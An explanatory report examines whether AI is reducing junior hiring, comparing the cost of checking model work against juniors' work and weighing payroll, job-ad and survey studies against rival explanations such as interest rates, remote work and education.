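Whether a junior or a model does a task, the employer pays to produce the work, check it, and fix any errors that get through. Using a model makes sense when the total cost is lower than it would be with a junior.

Suppose a junior is given two tasks that take three hours each. The standard task is a monthly sales report in a fixed format, and the judgement task is advising a client on which supplier to drop. A senior's hour costs $120, a junior's costs $40, and an error that gets through costs $1,000. All the figures are invented.

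| | Production | Checking | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task, junior | $120 | $30 | $20 | $170 |
| Standard task, model | $5 | $60 | $50 | $115 |
| Judgement task, junior | $120 | $60 | $100 | $280 |
| Judgement task, model | $5 | $180 | $150 | $335 |

The senior spends 15 minutes checking a sales report by the junior, and errors remain in 2% of these reports. Checking the model's version takes 30 minutes, and errors remain in 5%. The advice takes 30 minutes to check if a junior wrote it, with errors remaining in 10% of cases, and 90 minutes if a model did, with errors remaining in 15%.

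The model saves $115 on production for both the sales report and the advice. Extra checking and errors add back $60 for the report and $170 for the advice, so the model is cheaper only for the report. Small changes can reverse either result. If the senior could check the model's advice in an hour, the model's total cost would fall to $275, just below the junior's. If an error cost more than about $2,830, the junior would be cheaper for the sales report too.

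*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar calculation, but adds the cost of redoing work that fails the check. If 15% of the model's sales reports fail and a junior redoes each one for $120, the model's total cost per report rises by $18, to $133. The paper also lets the user choose how thoroughly to check, since obvious errors are easy to find but others may require recalculating the figures independently or hiring an outside expert. It assumes that a person's own work needs no checking, which is more realistic for an experienced worker than for a junior.

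Most junior jobs mix both kinds of task. Suppose a team has 60 standard tasks and 40 judgement tasks a month. On the figures above, the work would cost $21,400 if juniors did it all, $20,300 if a model did it all, and $18,100 if the model did the standard tasks and juniors did the rest. Splitting the work this way would cut junior hours from 300 a month to 120, so a firm with two juniors might keep one, who would do only judgement tasks. The senior would spend 50 hours a month checking instead of 35.

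### What German managers say they would do

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026), Vincent Rost and Fabian Stephany tested whether managers distinguish between tasks in this way. They surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and services such as tax advice. They addressed the questionnaire to chief executives and asked them to imagine needing more long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do.

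Rost and Stephany randomly assigned each firm one of two descriptions of that work. One described standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as maintaining data and answering recurring customer enquiries. The other described tasks requiring professional judgement, knowledge of context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

Managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.21 for standard tasks, and complex tasks lowered it by 0.54 points after adjustment for differences between firms. Even for standard tasks, the average was only just above the midpoint of 3, so managers were not eager to replace a new hire.

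Managers also rated how important it is for a person to review the AI's output. The average was 4.32 out of 5 for standard tasks and 0.15 points higher for complex ones. The score for standard tasks was already near the top of the scale, so it had little room to rise. The ratings also don't measure how much work review takes. A manager may consider review essential for both an address list and a client recommendation, even though the list takes minutes to check and the recommendation takes an afternoon.

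These answers are what managers said they would do in a hypothetical situation that left out wages, software prices and the quality of applicants. The closest evidence of actual behaviour comes from a box they could tick if their firm already used AI in this way. Of those who answered the question, 7.6% ticked it for standard tasks and 4.8% for complex ones. The difference is in the same direction as in the hypothetical answers, but few firms reported having made the switch.

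A firm's familiarity with AI mattered about as much as the task. The questionnaire listed six kinds of AI application, and willingness to use AI instead of hiring was 0.26 points higher for each additional kind a firm already used. This correlation may not be causal, since managers who are enthusiastic about AI may both buy more software and give more favourable answers. Still, firms with the same junior tasks may hand them over to AI years apart.

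Before managers read about the imaginary situation, they reported how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. More than 60% expected no effect. For entry-level staff, 31.3% expected a decrease and 5.5% an increase. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a decrease and 10.1% an increase. Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase for experienced staff, because somebody would have to oversee the AI.

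The survey counted firms, not jobs, so large hiring increases at a few firms could outweigh small cuts at many. Some managers may also be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to keep falling, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling.

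### Who has time to check

In the 100-task example, using a model saved the team money but took 15 more hours of senior time a month. If many firms do the same, experienced people may run out of time. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking becomes the scarce input as AI makes work cheap to produce. Training experienced people takes years, much longer than developers need to add computing power.

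Their model compares two costs for each task. A firm has reason to use AI when the AI costs less than a person's wage, but it can check the result only if checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. The cost of checking is

w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long an error takes to show, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth buying. Catalini and colleagues count this delay as a cost because somebody remains responsible for the result in the meantime.

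More experienced experts can judge work faster, but they charge more. Suppose an expert with twice the experience needs half the time, and hourly pay rises in proportion to experience to the power of 1.5. That expert then earns 2.8 times as much per hour, so each check costs 41% more.

AI can match invoices easily, and a person can easily check the results. AI may produce a marketing plan just as easily, but nobody may know for a year whether the plan was any good. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using AI for work like this without proper checks, especially where someone else bears the losses from failures.

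The supplier advice shows how this could happen. Suppose 40% of the model's advice and 20% of the junior's is wrong if nobody checks it, and each error costs $1,000, of which the firm pays $300 and the client pays the rest. Unchecked advice from the model then costs the firm $125, while the cheapest way to use the junior costs it $180. But when the client's losses are included, the model's unchecked advice costs $405, compared with $280 for advice that a junior writes and a senior checks. An employer that can pass on the cost of mistakes may therefore automate even a task that requires judgement.

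A shortage of senior time for checking could also help some juniors. If a senior's hour cost more than $340, the junior would again be the cheaper choice for the sales report, because the junior's version takes half as long to check. A firm could also have juniors do the first check. If a junior spends an hour checking the model's sales report and the senior then needs only ten minutes, the total is $115 when a senior's hour costs $120, the same as having the senior do the whole check. When a senior's hour costs $240, the total is $135 instead of $175. But juniors may lack the experience to notice what is wrong.

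The argument is theoretical, and checking may not stay scarce. Software can already test code and verify mathematical proofs. Catalini and colleagues assume AI can take over such mechanical checks, so their argument concerns only the checks that still need human judgement. They doubt that AI can safely do those too, because an AI checker trained like the system it checks is likely to miss the same errors. If developers solve that problem, firms could hand over many more tasks without needing more time from senior staff.

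### How junior posts have changed

If employers are handing over standard tasks, there should be fewer junior posts, and those that remain should be more demanding. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) looks for these changes in American job ads for software developers. It compares the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the year after, and counts a post as junior if the ad asked for three years' experience or less.

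Junior software job ads fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones. This fall was larger than in other computing occupations, and there was no clear change in mechanical engineering, where AI could do less of a junior's work. Software employers also asked for more experience, with the average rising from 5.30 to 5.64 years. Almost all of this increase occurred within the same job titles.

The two results overlap. An employer who raises the experience requirement from three years to four removes a junior post and adds a senior one, but the number of jobs stays the same. The fall in junior ads therefore includes some jobs that still exist but are now closed to beginners.

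The skills listed in the ads changed too. For each skill, Westby and colleagues compared the junior share of ads listing it with the share expected from the earlier trend. Junior jobs made up 16.7% of the ads listing problem solving, compared with an expected 13.1%, and 25.2% of those listing attention to detail, compared with an expected 23.2%. The gap was much larger for interpersonal communication, but only because its junior share would have fallen to zero if the earlier trend had continued.

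Asking for AI skills did not protect junior posts. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior ads that mentioned AI or machine learning fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or by 46%, while senior ones fell by 9%. (The paper gives the junior fall as 86%, which is the drop divided by the later number.)

This is consistent with firms giving routine coding to models and keeping juniors for harder work, but part of the change probably has other causes. Software hiring was already shrinking after the pandemic boom, and earlier research found that employers raise their requirements when applicants are plentiful. The shift towards senior posts also appeared almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have reorganised their work around it. The comparison with other computing occupations only partly controls for these other causes.

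*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that leading South Korean technology companies have also stopped openly recruiting groups of new engineers and now hire people with experience. Only 4.4% of job ads in the country's IT sector were for entry-level posts. The paper warns that it is hard to show that AI caused the decline in junior hiring.

Across the whole American economy, the tasks in job ads have changed much less. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million ads from January 2021 to June 2025. They used one language model to list the tasks in each ad and another to apply the usual exposure test to each task. The average exposure of junior ads fell from 0.435 before ChatGPT to 0.419 afterwards.

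Average exposure can fall because employers advertise different jobs or because they change the tasks in the same jobs. Suppose a firm advertises five copywriting jobs with an exposure of 0.8 and five shop jobs with an exposure of 0.1, for an average of 0.45. Replacing one copywriting job with a shop job would lower the average by 0.07. Keeping all ten jobs but changing the tasks in the copywriting jobs to reduce their exposure to 0.7 would lower it by 0.05.

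From the third quarter of 2023, changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52% of the change in exposure, changes in tasks within similar jobs for 39%, and the combination of the two for the rest. For junior ads, the shares were 60%, 18% and 22%. So junior work changed mainly because employers advertised different jobs, and less because they changed the tasks in similar ones. Software may be an exception, or employers there may be asking for more experience to do much the same tasks.

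Wang and colleagues do not show that AI caused these changes. Average exposure across all ads peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Still, their results indicate that fixed exposure scores miss part of what employers are doing, because those scores assume that an occupation's tasks stay the same.

### Which junior roles are easiest to hand over

Exposure scores alone don't show which roles are easiest to hand over, since senior job ads had an average exposure of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for junior ads. This is partly because many junior ads are for work in places such as shops. A senior analyst may also use AI to save hours on a forecast but still must decide what to forecast and whether to believe the result.

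The junior roles most at risk consist mainly of tasks that have a fixed form and can be checked quickly. A data clerk's records can be checked against their sources, and a junior bookkeeper's payments against the invoices. A support agent who answers recurring questions works from a written policy, and a junior programmer can often test small functions automatically. This is broadly consistent with payroll research cited by Westby and colleagues, in which entry-level employment fell most where AI automates work rather than assisting the people who do it.

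Other junior roles are safer because a language model can't do the physical work. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an ad for a junior retail sales associate had an exposure of only 0.07. Of its seven tasks, AI could substantially speed up only one, monitoring stock levels, and only with additional software. Greeting customers and filling shelves are standard tasks, but someone has to be in the shop to do them. Much of the work of care assistants and apprentice electricians also has to be done in person.

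Some desk jobs are hard to hand over because they depend on judgement and on information that nobody has written down. A trainee social worker may have to decide whether a family's short answers are a sign of danger, and a trainee auditor may have to question a warehouse manager about missing stock. A model can write up the notes, but a supervisor who wasn't there can't easily tell what it missed, and a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

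Many graduate jobs contain both kinds of work, in different proportions. One trainee lawyer may spend most of the week comparing contracts with a standard list of clauses, while another interviews clients and prepares for hearings. Whether handing over tasks reduces the number of jobs also depends on the firm's size. A firm with ten juniors who spend 60% of their time on standard tasks could hand those tasks over and manage with four, but a firm with one such junior would still need that person for the other 40%. In software, junior ads fell by about 20% relative to senior ones at the largest fifth of firms, compared with 13% at the rest. Large firms in the German survey were also the most likely to expect cuts in entry-level hiring, and 43% of those in the information economy did.

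## Whether AI explains the fall in young Americans' employment

If employers give junior tasks to models and then hire fewer juniors, the drop should eventually appear in payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for it in the records of ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. The study first appeared in August 2025, and its August 2026 revision covers pay up to June 2026.

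### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021, and counted full-time employees under 70. Their sample had between 3.5 million and 5 million workers a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a dashboard built on much the same data, puts the number of firms at 25,000.

ADP sorts job titles into more than 7,000 standard ones and matches each to an official occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave each occupation its exposure score from the 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, then ranked the occupations by score and divided them into fifths. Because they divided occupations rather than workers, the most exposed fifth employed 38.3% of the dashboard's workers in November 2022 and the least exposed employed 6.4%.

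About 30% of workers had no job title in the records. Where possible, the researchers filled the gap from the same person's earlier or later entries. Filling the gaps changes the size of the results but not their direction. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 12% with the gaps filled and by 8% without.

The headline result compares the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

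The 19% shortfall measures young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations against that in the less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If employment there had stayed flat, the shortfall would have been 11%. The comparison also assumes that employment in both groups would have grown equally fast without AI, which critics of the study dispute.

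In November 2022, 57% of these young workers were in the exposed occupations, so the 11% fall in those jobs reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in other occupations added back about 4 points, leaving a fall of 1.9%. Young people held about as many jobs at these firms as before, but fewer of the jobs were in offices and more were in work such as care and repairs.

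Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of job losses across the economy. A sharp fall among 22- to 25-year-olds hardly changes the total because they make up less than a tenth of the sample.

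The gap has grown since the first version of the study. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions reported a fall of 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.)

Firms shrank their young workforce by hiring less, which hurts people looking for a first job but not those who already have one. Young workers became less likely to quit or be dismissed in both the occupations most exposed to AI and those least exposed, and the rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed.

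Base pay changed little. Young workers' starting pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, and among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations at all ages. Employers may be reluctant to cut salaries, or may have cut bonuses and share awards, which the records don't include.

### Automation and codified knowledge

If AI explains the fall, young people's employment should have dropped most in occupations where people use AI to replace human work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of Claude use. Anthropic had Claude classify conversations as automation, where the user hands over a task, or augmentation, where the user works on it with the model. The researchers then estimated how employment changed with each kind of use, holding the other kind and the total amount of use constant.

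Employment among 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of automation (a typical difference between occupations). The fall was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point above 50. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. Later Claude data, from September 2025 to April 2026, gave similar results, with a fall of 8.4 points for the youngest group.

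This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why a general slump in office hiring would match how people use Claude. But the kinds of work that people hand over completely may also be routine work that employers were already cutting or moving abroad.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also scored occupations by how much codified knowledge they require, based mainly on formal education, and how much tacit knowledge, based mainly on work experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that need a lot of codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that need a lot of tacit knowledge. Both results fit the theory that AI replaces what graduates learned from books and makes experience more valuable. The result for tacit knowledge held up when the researchers controlled for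 the share of graduates in each occupation, but the result for codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant.

### Testing the rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect. Occupations with high exposure scores are mostly office jobs that need a degree and can be done at home, so anything else that reduced hiring for such jobs after 2022 could produce the same pattern.

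One way to test another explanation is to compare occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in some other respect. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth when the researchers held various characteristics constant. The sample that starts in 2018 has fewer firms but shows what happened before the pandemic.

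| Characteristic held constant | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the work can be done at home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

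Leaving out computing occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. This counts against two explanations specific to software: that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and that a 2022 tax change made American firms spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms can save money quickly by not hiring. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet objected to the payroll study on these grounds in *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation.

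In the payroll data, accounting for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result. Occupations with high AI exposure tend to be less sensitive than others, since rates affect construction workers far more than office staff. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss a software company that stopped hiring in 2022 because investors wanted profits sooner.

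Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, analyzed unemployment insurance claims and reached a different conclusion. Workers in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim than others, and this advantage shrank as interest rates rose. Exposed occupations appeared to suffer a large setback after ChatGPT's release, but it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for interest rates.

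Interest rates and AI use both rose after 2022, which makes their effects hard to separate using that period alone. But interest rates later stopped rising and then fell, while the gap for young workers in the payroll records kept growing until mid-2026. Tucker (2026) estimates in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025. So interest rates may have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the recent decline.

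### Remote work

Remote work could discourage employers from hiring juniors because beginners need more help than experienced staff, and help is harder to give at a distance. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their code, with the largest benefits for younger engineers and those newer to the firm.

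Lambert and Schindler model a junior as an investment. The junior's value to the firm is

(s + λV) / (r + λ + δ),

where s is what the junior's current work is worth each year after wages and supervision, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, V is the value of a senior, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. Suppose s is $2,000, V is $60,000, r is 5% and δ is 15%. If juniors take three years on average to become seniors, λ is one third and each junior is worth about $41,000 to the firm. If remote work stretches this to four years and adds $3,000 a year in supervision, the value falls to about $31,000. The figures are invented, but they show how a firm could lose interest in juniors without automating anything.

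To test this explanation, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job ads. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They gave each occupation one score for AI exposure and another for remote work, based on how many ads offered it in 2021 and 2022. The two rankings correlate at 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom.

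When the researchers analyzed AI exposure and remote work separately, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.59 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure and by 1.88 points for remote work. When they included both, the figure for remote work was still 1.57 points, but the figure for AI dropped to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant.

AI exposure can look important when studied alone because it partly reflects remote work. If the two scores have a correlation of about 0.7 in this sample, leaving out remote work changes the estimated effect of AI exposure from 0.45 points to 0.45 + 0.7 × 1.57, or about 1.55, which is close to the 1.59 that Lambert and Schindler found. A study that included only AI exposure would then overstate its effect more than threefold.

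They also compared firms that advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 with firms that did not but whose jobs were similarly exposed to both AI and remote work. By 2023 to 2025, the junior share of hiring had fallen by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that advertised remote work. This is stronger evidence than a score because it reflects what firms did, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

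When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's remote-work scores to the payroll data, the results changed little. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Payroll records include people who never update a LinkedIn profile, but they come only from ADP's clients. Lambert and Schindler also defined juniors by the seniority of the post, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the worker's age, so a 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job counts as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

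Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks have fairly high AI exposure but mostly can't work from home, so studying jobs like these makes it easier to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that people can't do at home, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. Remote work can't easily explain this, though older technology might, since online banking also reduces the need for tellers.

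Lambert and Schindler's comparison may also understate AI's role. Their remote-work score records what employers offered, while their AI score is an estimate from 2023 of what models might be able to do. In their simulations, errors in the AI score rarely made remote work look responsible for an effect of AI. But those errors were random, so the simulations didn't test a score that consistently missed abilities models gained after 2023. Lambert and Schindler say that their findings don't rule out large effects of AI on jobs.

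The two explanations might also be connected. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and put the routine ones into a form that machines can read. A manager who already sends a junior written instructions and gets a file back can send the same instructions to a model. If Deming is right, remote work made junior tasks easier to hand to AI, and dividing the blame between the two may not make much sense.

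### Education

Education is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap fell from 18 to 9 percentage points, and the result was only weakly significant. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is consistent with an effect as large as the original estimate or with no effect.

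Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates are struggling. If the cause is unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, an estimate without the adjustment will overstate AI's effect. But if AI replaces codified knowledge, which is mostly what degrees teach, its effects should appear in jobs that need degrees, and adjusting for education would remove part of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

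The data also lack a group of highly educated workers with very low AI exposure to compare with programmers and analysts, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, young employment fell overall and varied much less with AI exposure than in the full sample. That looks more like a problem for young graduates in general than one specific to jobs exposed to AI.

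In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, by contrast, the jobs most exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. A shortage of graduate jobs can't directly explain why, among workers without degrees, customer-service staff did worse than kitchen staff. The evidence from non-graduate jobs therefore supports a role for AI more clearly than the evidence from graduate jobs, which receive most of the attention.

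### The pandemic boom and the decline before ChatGPT

During the pandemic, office workers kept their jobs while restaurants and shops closed. In the payroll data, young employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its 2018–19 level by about November 2022. The end of the pandemic boom could explain the fall up to then, but the decline continued for another three and a half years.

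Even so, the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after the release. They also found, from more than ten million LinkedIn profiles, that people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to get jobs in the most exposed 10% of occupations. This shortfall appeared months before the release. These graduates also got fewer of the best-paid jobs, which suggests that their difficulties extended beyond work that AI can do.

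Frank and colleagues used university syllabuses to estimate how much graduates' courses covered AI-exposed tasks. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these tasks found work slightly faster. If models had made graduates' skills worthless, this group should have suffered most. But the effect was small and students choose their own courses, so this is weak evidence that the courses helped.

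Unemployment claims are also a poor way to detect the change seen in the payroll records. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a firm that stops recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone doesn't add to the number of claims. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this, so they turned to LinkedIn data. But their data on when graduates started jobs end in December 2024, and much of the growth in the payroll gap came later.

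A general slowdown in hiring could also be mistaken for an effect specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation employs 400 people aged 22 to 25, 100 of each age, all hired at 22. Each year 100 turn 26 and leave the age group. If firms hire 80 people a year instead of 100 and dismiss nobody, the group shrinks to 320 after four years, while the number of 40-year-olds doesn't change. Occupations where people start at 18 would show a smaller fall at ages 22 to 25, because many of those turning 22 already have jobs. Since occupations exposed to AI hire more people after university, they would seem worse affected even if hiring fell equally everywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where this difference in starting ages is smaller.

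The timing makes it unlikely that language models started the decline. Few firms could have replaced juniors with the models of early 2022, or even with the first version of ChatGPT. Remote work could explain the decline only if its effect was delayed, because it spread in 2020 and junior hiring fell two years later. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers changed their hiring only once they saw that emergency remote work would become permanent.

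AI is a more plausible cause of the later job losses. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline in entry-level employment became noticeable only in 2024. By then, models were much better and many more firms used them. Other forces may therefore have started the decline, and AI may have prolonged it. If so, looking for a sudden break in November 2022 would miss AI's effect, while attributing every loss since then to AI would exaggerate it.

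### How far other records agree

ADP's clients tend to be larger than the typical American employer, and the sample has a larger share of workers in manufacturing and in AI-exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points. The survey estimate had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so there may have been no gap.

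In professional services, information and finance, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ on education, health care and public administration, where ADP's records show a gap of 7.4 points but the most exposed occupations in the survey grew 24.5 points more than the least exposed. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau adjusts its figures for immigration. A count of survey respondents without those adjustments gave an overall gap of 4.7 points.

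So the payroll study is good evidence about offices in a few industries but a poor guide to the size of any national effect. It may also miss some young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire but who found similar work at small new firms, which are scarce in the sample.

Tucker used government records that link employers and employees. These cover far more firms than the payroll study but identify the industry instead of the occupation. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries, with each state's industries counted separately, fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but was stable in less exposed industries. As in the payroll study, the main cause of the fall was reduced hiring.

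Hiring rates in the exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but this didn't restore the lost jobs. The rates recovered only because they are measured against employment, which had fallen. If an industry's employment falls from 100 to 88, for example, it needs only 17.6 hires instead of 20 to reach a hiring rate of 20%.

Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and by more for young workers than for older ones in the same industries. But some of the estimates suggest trends had begun to change around the start of the pandemic. As with the software job ads, the fall came too soon for most firms to have reorganised their work. Firms may have paused recruitment because of what they expected AI to do, or something else that happened at the same time may have caused the fall.

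### Unemployment among graduates

Public concern about AI and young people often starts from unemployment figures. Fortune (2026) reported in June that 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of all workers. According to SIEPR, the graduates' rate had risen by 1.6 percentage points in three years.

These figures alone are weak evidence about AI's effect. The economist Torsten Slok dates the divergence between young graduates and everyone else to about April 2022. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis in which remote work helped explain the rise in graduate unemployment but AI did not. Lambert and Schindler cite a related estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the increase since 2019.

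Unemployment among workers of all ages shows no sign of an AI effect either. Since 2022, it has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no general job losses, and it rules out a large rise in unemployment from AI so far.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. However, people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that many 22 to 25-year-olds without degrees have recently stopped looking. If ten in a hundred are unemployed and four of them give up, the rate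 falls from 10% to 6.3%, although nobody has found a job. Comparing unemployment rates can therefore make graduates seem to be doing worse, relative to non-graduates, than they are. Counts of people in work, like those in the payroll study, avoid this problem.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check which employers had adopted AI, because exposure scores don't show this and ADP hides its clients' identities from researchers. They instead grouped states by how much their workers used Claude. Young employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest. But states with heavy AI use may also have more technology firms and more remote work, which could explain some of the difference.

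To measure the effect nationally, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would want frequent records of every worker in the country, including age and occupation. Frank and colleagues call for records that link workers to firms and show when each firm began using language models. Lambert and Schindler add that AI adoption would have to vary independently of remote work. For example, researchers could compare two accounting firms that have the same remote-work policy and the same clients, but only one of which uses a model to match invoices. If that firm then recruited fewer trainees than the other, the difference would be hard to attribute to interest rates, remote work or a surplus of graduates.

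## What firms' records and other countries show

The American payroll study shows that employment of young workers fell in occupations exposed to AI, but it can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring them were the ones using AI. Studies that compare firms come closer to answering this, but their results differ. Junior employment fell at American firms that adopted AI, while in Denmark it changed no differently at firms that adopted AI than at firms that didn't.

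### Comparing firms instead of occupations

Every accountant in the country has the same exposure score, so researchers can't use it to separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that affected accountants. Comparing two accounting firms, only one of which uses AI, comes closer to isolating AI's effects, because a general slump would hit both.

But the two firms may differ in other ways. A software company that hired too many people in 2021 may be quick to adopt AI and may cut its graduate intake, without the AI causing the cut. Researchers therefore check whether junior hiring at adopters and other firms followed similar trends before adoption. This helps, but it can't rule out a shock that arrived at the same time as the AI.

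Adoption is also hard to observe, because staff often use chatbots without telling anyone. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 10% at firms that use it, and a fifth of the firms recorded as non-adopters use it too. Junior employment at the recorded non-adopters then falls by 2% on average, so the measured gap between the two groups is 8 percentage points instead of 10.

Firms can affect each other too. Suppose adopters and non-adopters normally hire 100 graduates each. If adopters hire 90 and the other ten graduates find jobs at non-adopters, which then hire 110, the gap is 20 even though nobody is out of work. If non-adopters also hire only 90, because they expect to use AI next year, the gap is zero even though AI has eliminated 20 jobs. Comparing firms measures how adopters differ from the rest but can't measure the change across the whole economy, which economists call the "missing intercept"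 problem.

### American firms that advertise for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. Their May 2026 revision uses LinkedIn profiles and job ads up to March 2025. The data company Revelio Labs ranks each job on a seven-level scale, based on its title and the person's work history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the lowest two levels as junior.

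They treat a firm as an adopter if it ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. They searched almost 200 million ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then had a language model read the 603,152 matches and pick out the integrator jobs. It rejected, for example, a customer-service job at an AI company. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one integrator ad. These firms made up 3.7% of the sample's firms but about 16% of its employment.

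Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

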